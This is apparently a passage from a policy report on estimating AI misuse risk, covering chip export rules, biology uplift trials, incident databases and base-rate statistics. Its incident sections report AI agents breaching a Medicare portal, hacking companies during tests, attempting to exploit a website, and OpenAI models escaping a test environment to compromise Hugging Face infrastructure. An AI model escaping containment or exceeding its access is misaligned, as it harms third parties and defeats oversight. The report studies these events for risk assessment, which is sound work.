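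All these estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model is released, but as Raschka notes, developers may have had the same abilities earlier in private models. If a developer warns defenders during that earlier period, they have more time than the published lag. Theft of a closed model's weights would leave them less.

### Investment, chip supply and export rules

The developer also has to judge how the market will change after release. Spending on data centres comes before chips, chips before training, and training before a new model, so each gives some warning of the next. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles about every nine months. They also report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United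 States and about 10% to China.

Trend forecasts cover how far additional computing power raises capability. For a market analysis, the distribution of computing power matters as much as the total, because the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese developers. A chip shortage in China could lengthen the lag between open-weight models and the frontier, even if frontier progress speeds up.

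A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may cause such a shortage. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, said the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

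The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its operations. An Nvidia H100, a 2022 chip, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold, far fewer than a frontier training cluster uses. Operators cannot stay below it by splitting the work between linked data centres. Those already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

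Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) report the first signs of an effect. They say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. They also say Z.ai has missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimates that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months.

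Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose Moonshot were the only leading open developer and each of its models came out two months behind the frontier. The lag would then grow by a day every day until the next release, so it would average five months with a release every six months and eight months with a release every year.

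Planning on the longer figure would be unwise yet, because Moonshot assumed a complete cut-off in its estimate, licences may still be granted, and other developers may fill the gap. In November Z.ai also released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs like models three or four times as large. If such efficiency gains continue, having fewer chips will cause a smaller delay than would be expected from the raw numbers.

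Rental prices are a faster but more ambiguous indicator. The hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 to $7.19, between the end of October and late November. Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones at the time, which suggests that demand had weakened, but new supply would also lower the price. A developer could record in its log which of these signs would lead it to revise the lag, such as two successive open releases arriving later than expected.

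### Whether asset prices forecast AI progress

Investors have money at stake, so their prices might contain a forecast that a developer could use for free. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish looked for one in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. They started from a standard relationship in economics:

r ≈ ρ + p + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, p is the yearly probability of human extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption and θ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect to die. Real rates should therefore rise if people expect transformative AI, whether they think it will enrich everyone or kill everyone.

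With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a yearly extinction risk of 2% would add two percentage points. In early 2023, long-term inflation-protected US bonds paid between 1% and 2%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years. If the markets were wrong, anyone who knew better could make money by betting that rates would rise.

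That last step is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who expects extinction gains from borrowing only by spending the money beforehand, and few people can borrow large sums for decades without collateral. A fund that bets on higher interest rates may lose money for years before other investors agree with it. A small group of well-informed investors may therefore be unable to move the price of government bonds. The link between growth and interest rates is also uncertain, because workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down.

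Other forces can easily hide the effect of AI expectations on bond yields. The real yield on ten-year US bonds rose from about −1% at the end of 2021 to about 1.5% a year later, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI news by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks. In the formula above, lower yields correspond to lower expected growth or a lower probability of extreme outcomes, whereas yields would have risen if investors had seen transformative AI approaching. With so few releases, though, other news could account for some of the movement.

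A developer could not use even a perfect forecast of economic growth to tell when models will gain dangerous capabilities, because a model can become able to build exploits long before AI visibly affects national income. The low interest rates of early 2023 were compatible with everything GLM-5.3 could do in 2026.

Share prices can fall while AI capabilities are improving. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the worst day of the sell-off to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction. In the same weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index, and Bogaart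 and colleagues noted that its score was higher than an earlier trend had predicted.

Share prices reflect expected profits, so they may fall while risk rises. Cheap open models, for example, can reduce the profits of closed developers and also make misuse easier. Prediction markets are closer to what a developer needs to know because they pay out on a stated event. The sell-off could still slow the development of later models if companies can no longer borrow to buy chips, but the first signs would be cancelled orders and delayed data centres, which a developer can track directly.

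## Using the scientific literature to find what limits an attacker

Market research can show which tools an attacker could get, but not whether those tools help where attackers fail. Even perfect instructions don't help much if someone understands a procedure but can't carry it out. Before designing tests, a developer therefore needs to know which steps of a harmful pathway are hard without AI, and whether people fail at them for lack of knowledge or for lack of practical skill. A literature review is the main way to find out.

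The examples below come mostly from biology. Chemical risks have had less attention, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed research synthesis chaired by Yoshua Bengio. A review of a chemical scenario will therefore probably leave more gaps in the log.

### Expert reviews of bottlenecks

A review usually starts with experts' accounts of what makes an attack difficult. For biological weapons, much of the debate is about "tacit knowledge", the know-how people normally pick up by working in a laboratory rather than by reading. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main obstacle, written advice from a chatbot should help only a little.

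Experts disagree about how much the need for tacit knowledge protects against biological misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites some who think that acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on attackers' inexperience. The two views conflict only in part, because obtaining regulated materials is not a laboratory skill. A developer can list the steps separately to see which ones the experts dispute.

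Such reviews are better at identifying the hard steps than at judging how hard they are. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used expert advice and pilot tests to plan a laboratory trial. The experts' list of steps was useful, but the trial was needed to measure how hard the steps were. The researchers expected novices to struggle with growing cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of those without AI managed it. They also expected about 19% of the same group to complete the core sequence of tasks, and fewer than 7% did.

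### What uplift studies have found

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest of its kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

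The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that there was no effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The top of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, which would matter a great deal for a risk estimate.

The secondary results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team monitored, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to 2.62.

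Models of the same generation helped much more with work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. The comparison group could search the internet but not use AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts without it. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the way the novices used the models kept them from getting all the available help.

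*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found a problem with the explanation, which these two studies together seem to suggest, that AI supplies the knowledge and hands-on skill is the remaining bottleneck. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND went back to the records of the laboratory trial, in which one task began with a planning step that needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who reached this step as passing, because the materials they requested included the right ones. But many had requested several alternatives, and their notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a workable plan. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was closer to 41% (12 of 29) than to 21% (12 of 56).

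The models had often given wrong advice at the planning step. Some failures that looked like a lack of skill came from a lack of correct information, which a better model can supply. The 29 may also have been more able than the rest, so 41% is probably too high for the whole group.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either a search engine or a model that had not yet been released. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tool had been used. The researchers, mostly from Amazon, counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for plans revised with the model's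 help.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and they no longer did after Amazon added safeguards. The biological plans showed no material uplift, but the main text gives no confidence intervals, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the study could have missed. The graders also rated the model's instructions as expert-level often enough to pass the study's threshold for all four kinds of weapon. Rating a model's instructions is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people's plans improve.

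Small studies can be nearly uninformative. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), ten people planned a hypothetical virus reconstruction with the new model Beam and ten with a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. But with one of ten Beam users scoring above zero, the true rate of such scores could be as high as 45% (the top of an exact 95% confidence interval). The study also had no internet-only group, so it can't establish whether either model helps.

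### Why a result may not carry over to a newer model

A study measures what particular people did with particular models, and both change quickly. In an essay published by METR (2026), one of the laboratory trial's organisers notes that developers launched four frontier models during the trial. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models were much worse at handling poorly written questions.

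The records allow a rough estimate of the effect of such an improvement. If a newer model had led all 60 people to a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 people would have completed that task instead of 12. The estimate covers only one of the three core tasks, and the 41% may be too high for weaker participants, but it is a reason not to enter "no uplift" in a risk model for a late-2026 system.

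Users are also likely to get better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although photographs might have helped the models identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so practice alone may not be enough.

Automation could change what limits an attacker. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. Such laboratories can reduce the practical skill their users need. But people built and stocked AutoDNA and dealt with some equipment failures, and its creators did not test whether novices could use it for dangerous work.

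A trial with novices is also weak evidence about attackers who have some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. They are also harder to study. The METR essay points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit, and that success is harder to define for new research than for established procedures. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

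The result for the internet-only group is the most reusable part of an uplift study. The finding that 6.6% of novices completed the core tasks without AI does not depend on any model, so a developer can still use it to estimate what novices could do in a world without AI. To decide whether to release one more model, the developer would need a comparison group with access to current open-weight models.

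The METR essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, so a developer of open-weight models would need the evidence before release.

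### Changing the evaluation to fit the bottleneck

A knowledge quiz can rule out a risk while models do badly on it, because a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks. Once models score as well as experts, the quiz can no longer rule out the risk, and a developer has to test whether the knowledge leads to successful action.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found a gap between choosing specialised biology software and operating it. They asked seven models which software suited a given purpose, and many answered about 80% of the plain questions correctly. Accuracy fell for all seven when the questions described a realistic project. Most models could not consistently operate the two tools they were tested on, often because they mishandled data.

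A developer that replaces a quiz with a practical test will not always get a more reassuring result, and might find stronger evidence of danger. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives AI agents multi-step tasks that combine biology and software, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts.

Each finding about a bottleneck should lead to a specific change in the tests:

| Finding | Weaker test | Better test |
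|---|---|---|
| Novices fail at planning because they get wrong advice | Quiz questions written by experts | Novices' own questions put to the new model, with experts judging whether the advice would work |
| Models know about tools but use them unreliably | Quiz about the tools | Practical task with a harmless stand-in, repeated to measure reliability |
| Hardly anyone completes the whole pathway | Completion rate alone | Completion rate, plus progress at each step, time taken and number of attempts |
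| People with some training may gain more | Novices only | A second set of participants with university-level training |
| Attackers already have other models | Internet-only comparison | Three groups: internet only, best available rival, new model |

The first change is probably the cheapest, because a developer can reuse questions from an earlier trial, with the participants' consent, instead of recruiting people. It could show within days whether an earlier cause of failure had disappeared, though it would not measure practical skill.

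The literature should also determine the size of a new study. Hong and colleagues chose their sample size expecting AI to raise the completion rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, as they observed, a study would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If that is too many, the developer can make the task easier, allow more time or measure intermediate steps.

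### How a literature review can mislead

Some papers are already out of date when they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, called the evidence of real-world uplift mixed, because one recent study had found substantial help with tasks related to acquiring biological weapons while earlier ones had found little or none. It mentioned the industry-funded laboratory trial as still unreported, but the results appeared the same month. Some of the older findings are about much weaker models. For example, an often-cited RAND exercise published in 2024 used models from the summer of 2023. The log should therefore record which models a study tested and when, as well as its publication date.

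Other evidence never becomes public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that governments often classify relevant data, especially about state actors, and that developers withhold some results as too sensitive. Studying weapons development directly risks breaching national security laws or treaties, so researchers often use harmless substitute tasks. A lack of published evidence that AI helps with a step is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't. A developer can ask a government institute whether it knows of anything that would change the conclusion, even if the institute can't share the details.

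Publication bias, the tendency for some results to be published more readily than others, could skew the evidence in either direction. Journals tend to favour positive findings, but a laboratory might keep an alarming result private, and a company has an interest in publishing a reassuring one about its own model. Registering a study in advance, as Hong and colleagues did, helps because others can notice if the results never appear. A reviewer should search the registries for studies with missing results and record who paid for each published study. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models, helped fund the laboratory trial, although Hong and colleagues state that funders had no authority over its design.

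One finding can look like several when it is repeated across papers or within one. The claim that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists at solving laboratory problems appears in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the METR essay, and Zhang and colleagues make the same claim about "the leading reasoning model". All three rely on one benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. In their survey of earlier work, Gupta and colleagues describe the 2024 RAND exercise twice, first under RAND's name and then under its lead author's, as if it were two studies.

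Errors can spread in the same way. The study by Zhang and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.16 for novices with AI, but its abstract describes them as 4.16 times "more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5, so a risk model that multiplied a success rate by 4.16 would overstate the effect.

To avoid double counting, a reviewer can trace every figure to the experiment that produced it and give each experiment one row in the log, with later summaries and reanalyses listed under it. Noting shared authors also helps. SecureBio staff contributed to the computer-based study, the reanalysis of the laboratory trial and the essay on tacit knowledge, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among three unconnected teams, though the overlap doesn't make the work wrong.

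### GovAI's proposals for comparable assessments

Even a reviewer who avoids these mistakes can't easily combine the studies. Hong and colleagues excluded people with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, while Gupta and colleagues required at least one relevant college course for most of their scenarios. The outcomes ranged from completed laboratory work to experts' opinions of a written plan. Gupta and colleagues also cite a review that found none of the developers' model reports it examined met a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations.

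GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, identifies this lack of comparability as an obstacle to oversight by the AI Office. It also finds that developers pay inconsistent attention to situations other than a standard public release, and that the Office has little insight into how they respond to new findings. Its nine recommendations cover five priority areas:

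- evaluating the biological risks of trusted-access programmes, which give selected users special access to a model
- monitoring biological risks after release, with procedures for escalation and incident reporting
- reporting how well safeguards work and how they hold up against misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting biological uplift in a standard format.

The last of these would help literature reviewers most. For the studies above to be comparable, a standard entry would need to include at least the model version, the state of its safeguards, the participants' training, what the comparison group could use, the task, and the result with its confidence interval. If developers reported these for every study, reviewers would not have to work out from the text that the Beam study had no internet-only group.

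The recommendation on trusted access affects which studies are relevant. A trial run without safety classifiers, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, may be a better guide to a programme with relaxed safeguards than to a public release. The risk also depends on who gets access and what training they have, so a study of novices could be the wrong evidence for a programme open only to biologists.

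Linking thresholds to named responses would require developers to decide in advance what to do if, for example, a study found that a model doubled novices' completion rate. The METR essay recommends similar preparation because safeguards can take months to develop. GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet the Code's general requirements, but some depend on the AI Office issuing new guidance or revising the Code.

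## Using incident records to set base rates

The literature can show where attackers fail, but a developer also needs to know how often attacks happen and how much damage they do. Incident records are the main source for both. They supply base rates, meaning how often an event happens in a reference class, such as how often ransomware attacks hit firms of a given size, before considering the specifics of a case.

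### What the main sources count

The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, indexes real-world harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a report for its editors to review. Each incident gets a number, and by mid-November 2026 the highest was 1828. Most entries have little to do with catastrophic risks. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) put 27 of the 148 incidents added from May to July under scams and impersonation, 25 under political influence, and only 11 under agents and cybersecurity. One of the 11 was a ransomware operation reportedly driven by a language model.

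The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a much larger collection. It listed about 19,533 events at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,629 in mid-September, a rise of roughly 24 a day. Language models sort news coverage into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could, and the total includes both. Of 17 entries dated 1 December, six were hazards, including a central bank's warning, a credit agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit.

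According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. Because the tracker takes its incidents from the database, a developer that finds the same case in both has found only one record of it.

Developers also publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have detected on their own services. These are case studies with no running total, but they can include a count of attempts, which the databases lack. In a November 2025 report on a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign, Anthropic said the attackers had used Claude against about 30 targets and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The developer's logs also show what the model did at each step. But a developer knows only about the cases it detects, and it chooses which ones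 to publish.

Ordinary crime and loss data are far more plentiful than records in AI incident databases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of about $16.6 billion. Police records, victim surveys, insurance claims and trackers of ransomware groups seldom show whether the offender used AI, but a developer estimating how many ransomware attacks happen each year does not need to know that at first. These data are usually the better starting point for estimating how often something happens, and the AI databases are more useful for finding scenarios that nobody had thought of.

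### Why raw counts mislead

The AI Incident Database counts each incident once, though an incident can be almost any size. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese scam ring that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people. Incident 1828 covers three events in which AI agents under test interacted with Epoch AI's staff and website, including attempts to exploit the website.

The OECD's monitor can also count one event twice. On 1 December it listed a breach of Canadian government networks, and it included what appears to be the same breach in an entry about a British test on a simulated network. The test harmed nobody, but the monitor classed the combined entry as an incident. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that an article published more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry.

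Many cases never reach a database, or reach it late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it classed as "critical" until months after they happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two other delays. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

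Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, relays an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Most were probably minor, but the public databases contain only a tiny fraction of them. Because of reporting delays, the latest few months of any record will also tend to show too few incidents, so a developer should leave those months out of a rate or correct their counts upwards.

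Counts also depend on where people look. Judging by their titles, 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concerned Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 in the political category. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through local coverage. This preserved cases the international press had missed, but Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Some incidents in the batch dated from 2021 or earlier, so the number added in a quarter doesn't show how many happened that quarter.

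The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted reports into 14 themes and found that some, such as synthetic media or cyberattacks, can gain or lose attention relative to the others. A theme's share of coverage can fall while the harm grows, if the media shift their attention to another subject.

Even a complete count of harms would not give a rate per use, because nobody counts the uses. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. If use of AI doubled each year, the rate per use fell by a quarter each year. The OECD instead divides incidents by the number of AI news events, and by that measure they have declined. This corrects for the growing coverage of AI but does not measure use, so a surge in stories about AI companies' share prices would lower the rate even if the technology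 were no safer.

Severity ratings are less reliable than charts make them look. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final consensus at least that well, but matching such low human agreement is a weak test. A developer that needs losses in dollars should go back to the original reports.

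A developer with two independently compiled lists of incidents can use their overlap to estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one list has 60 cases, another has 40, and 20 appear on both. The second list caught a third of the cases on the first, so its 40 cases are probably about a third of the total, which would be 120. The two lists together contain 80 cases, so about 40 are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if both lists depend on the press, because well-publicised cases are likely to be on both and obscure ones on neither. Police records and a developer's own misuse logs would be a better pair.

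### Deciding whether AI played a part

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Binance's investigation, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that only the tool, which belonged to Binance, was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

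If Segal is right, the theft is evidence about the danger of giving AI tools access to a company's systems, and only weak evidence about how much a model helps attackers. A log with a single column for "AI involved" would not record this distinction and could lead analysts to count the whole $6.3 billion as losses from AI-assisted hacking. The FBI had also blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, so very large thefts of this kind belong in the baseline too.

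The outages of November 2026 are harder to classify. Between 11 and 17 November, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. But organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found, and hurried patching can cause faults. The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to such patching.

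Whether the NSA's outage was an AI incident depends on the definition. The OECD's definition includes harm that the use of AI leads to "directly or indirectly", so an outage caused by a rushed patch could arguably qualify. A developer estimating how often attackers succeed with AI should leave the outage out. It might be relevant to a different scenario, in which models find flaws faster than organisations can safely fix them.

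It therefore helps to log who used the AI (attacker, victim or defender), at which step, how good the evidence is, and whether the event would probably have happened without AI. The developer can then calculate the rate under more than one reading of the records. If AI clearly helped in 4 of last year's attacks and may have helped in another 6, the count is between 4 and 10. If there is a 30% chance that AI helped in each doubtful case, the best estimate is 5.8. The log should keep the range next to that estimate because the 30% is a guess.

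### Estimating the rate of events that have not happened

Some of the most serious scenarios, such as a mass-casualty biological attack planned with AI, have no publicly known case. A clean record still provides some information. Suppose that events happen independently at a constant rate of λ a year. The number of events in n years then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

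e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After three years without an event, the upper bound is about one event a year. Lowering it to one a century would take 300 years without an event, and general-purpose AI has existed for only a few. The same rule works for attempts. If 3,000 recorded attempts have all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 0.1%. If one event has occurred, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 a year for a three-year record.

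Combining data from many companies doesn't avoid the problem. If 20 developers have each gone three years without an event, the bound is 3/60, or 0.05 events per developer per year, which is again one event a year for all 20 together.

The bound also assumes that every event is noticed and recorded, and that the rate of events is constant. These assumptions rarely hold for AI. If only one event in five is recorded, the bound after three years without a recorded event is five a year instead of one. If use of a risky capability doubles every year and the risk per use stays the same, those three years provide only as much evidence as 1.75 years at the latest level of use (1 + ½ + ¼). The bound is then about 1.7 events for the latest year and about 3.4 for the coming year, when use doubles again.

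An upper bound is not a best estimate. To get one, a developer can combine the record with a prior, which expresses what it believed about the rate beforehand. For a Poisson rate, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, a shape a and a number of prior years b. Its mean is a/b. After k events in t further years, the mean becomes:

(a + k) / (b + t)

The prior acts like an earlier record of *a* events in *b* years. If the shape *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 10, the estimate starts at 0.5/10, or 0.05 events a year. Three more years without an event would lower it to 0.5/13, or about 0.038. One event in those three years would raise it to 1.5/13, or about 0.115.

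After the three clean years, this calculation puts a 95% probability on a rate below about 0.15 a year, while the record alone allowed a rate of one. The difference comes entirely from the prior. Priors with the same mean can also react very differently to the same evidence:

| Prior (each with a mean of 0.05 a year) | After three clean years | After one event in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Shape 0.05, 1 prior year | 0.013 | 0.263 |
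| Shape 0.5, 10 prior years | 0.038 | 0.115 |
| Shape 5, 100 prior years | 0.049 | 0.058 |

A developer should record where both the prior mean and the number of prior years came from. A long history of similar attacks without AI might justify 10 prior years. It would be hard to justify 100 for a technology that changes every few months, because the estimate would barely move when something went wrong. The prior also has to come from different evidence than the incident record, or the same years without incidents will count twice.

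Choosing the reference class can be a bigger problem than calculating the rate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical risk assessment, which developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries, assumes that engineers can broadly identify in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption fits general-purpose AI poorly. Even a carefully updated rate for known kinds of attack leaves out kinds that nobody has yet listed.

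### Measuring a baseline without AI

To estimate what AI as a whole adds to a risk, a developer needs to know how often attackers would succeed without it. This rate is getting harder to measure, because recent records mix attackers who use AI with those who don't. For example, one of the OECD's December entries is a report that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to multiple attacks by hackers using AI-driven tools against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure.

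Let s be the share of attempts that use AI, and suppose that AI multiplies the chance of success by u. If the chance without AI is q₀, the success rate in the records is:

q = q₀ × (1 − s + s × u)

Suppose that the recorded success rate, q, is 12%, and that using AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by a factor, u, of 1.5. If attackers use AI in 20% of attempts, the success rate without AI is 10.9%. If they use it in 80%, it is 8.6%. The records rarely include s, the share of attempts that use AI, so the developer can't tell which figure is right.

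If 80% of attempts already use AI, the correct rate for attackers with AI is about 12.9%. Multiplying the recorded 12% by 1.5 gives 18%, which counts AI's effect twice because the recorded rate already includes attempts that used AI.

Data from before attackers adopted AI avoid this mixing, but defences, police action and the ransomware business have all changed since then, as the fall in payments to LockBit's partners showed. Jackson and colleagues add that the usual methods for quantifying cyber risk assume human attackers whose behaviour is fairly stable, so old data may also describe the wrong kind of attacker.

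A developer needs incident records from before widespread AI adoption to judge the total risk from AI, but not to decide whether to release one more model. It should give the baseline without AI as a range and keep dated copies of these records, because later revisions may make the originals impossible to reconstruct.

### What developers must report

Mandatory reports could eventually provide better records than the press does. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". In the Code, Samwald and colleagues turn this into deadlines for an initial report, which run from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

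| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The involvement can be indirect, and a signatory must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was a cause. The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and any response. The signatory must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. A final report, including a root-cause analysis, is due within 60 days after that. Signatories must keep the records for at least five years, and they must also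 search for incidents themselves in sources such as media reports, research papers and incident databases.

The Commission has published a reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If developers fill it in consistently, the AI Office will be able to compare and count cases. Other developers may not benefit. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (September 2026) points out that the EU's rules don't require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry.

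The rules also have a gap in coverage, because the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that it was reportable, because nobody died or was injured and the breach caused no serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or infringement of fundamental rights. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but are not binding.

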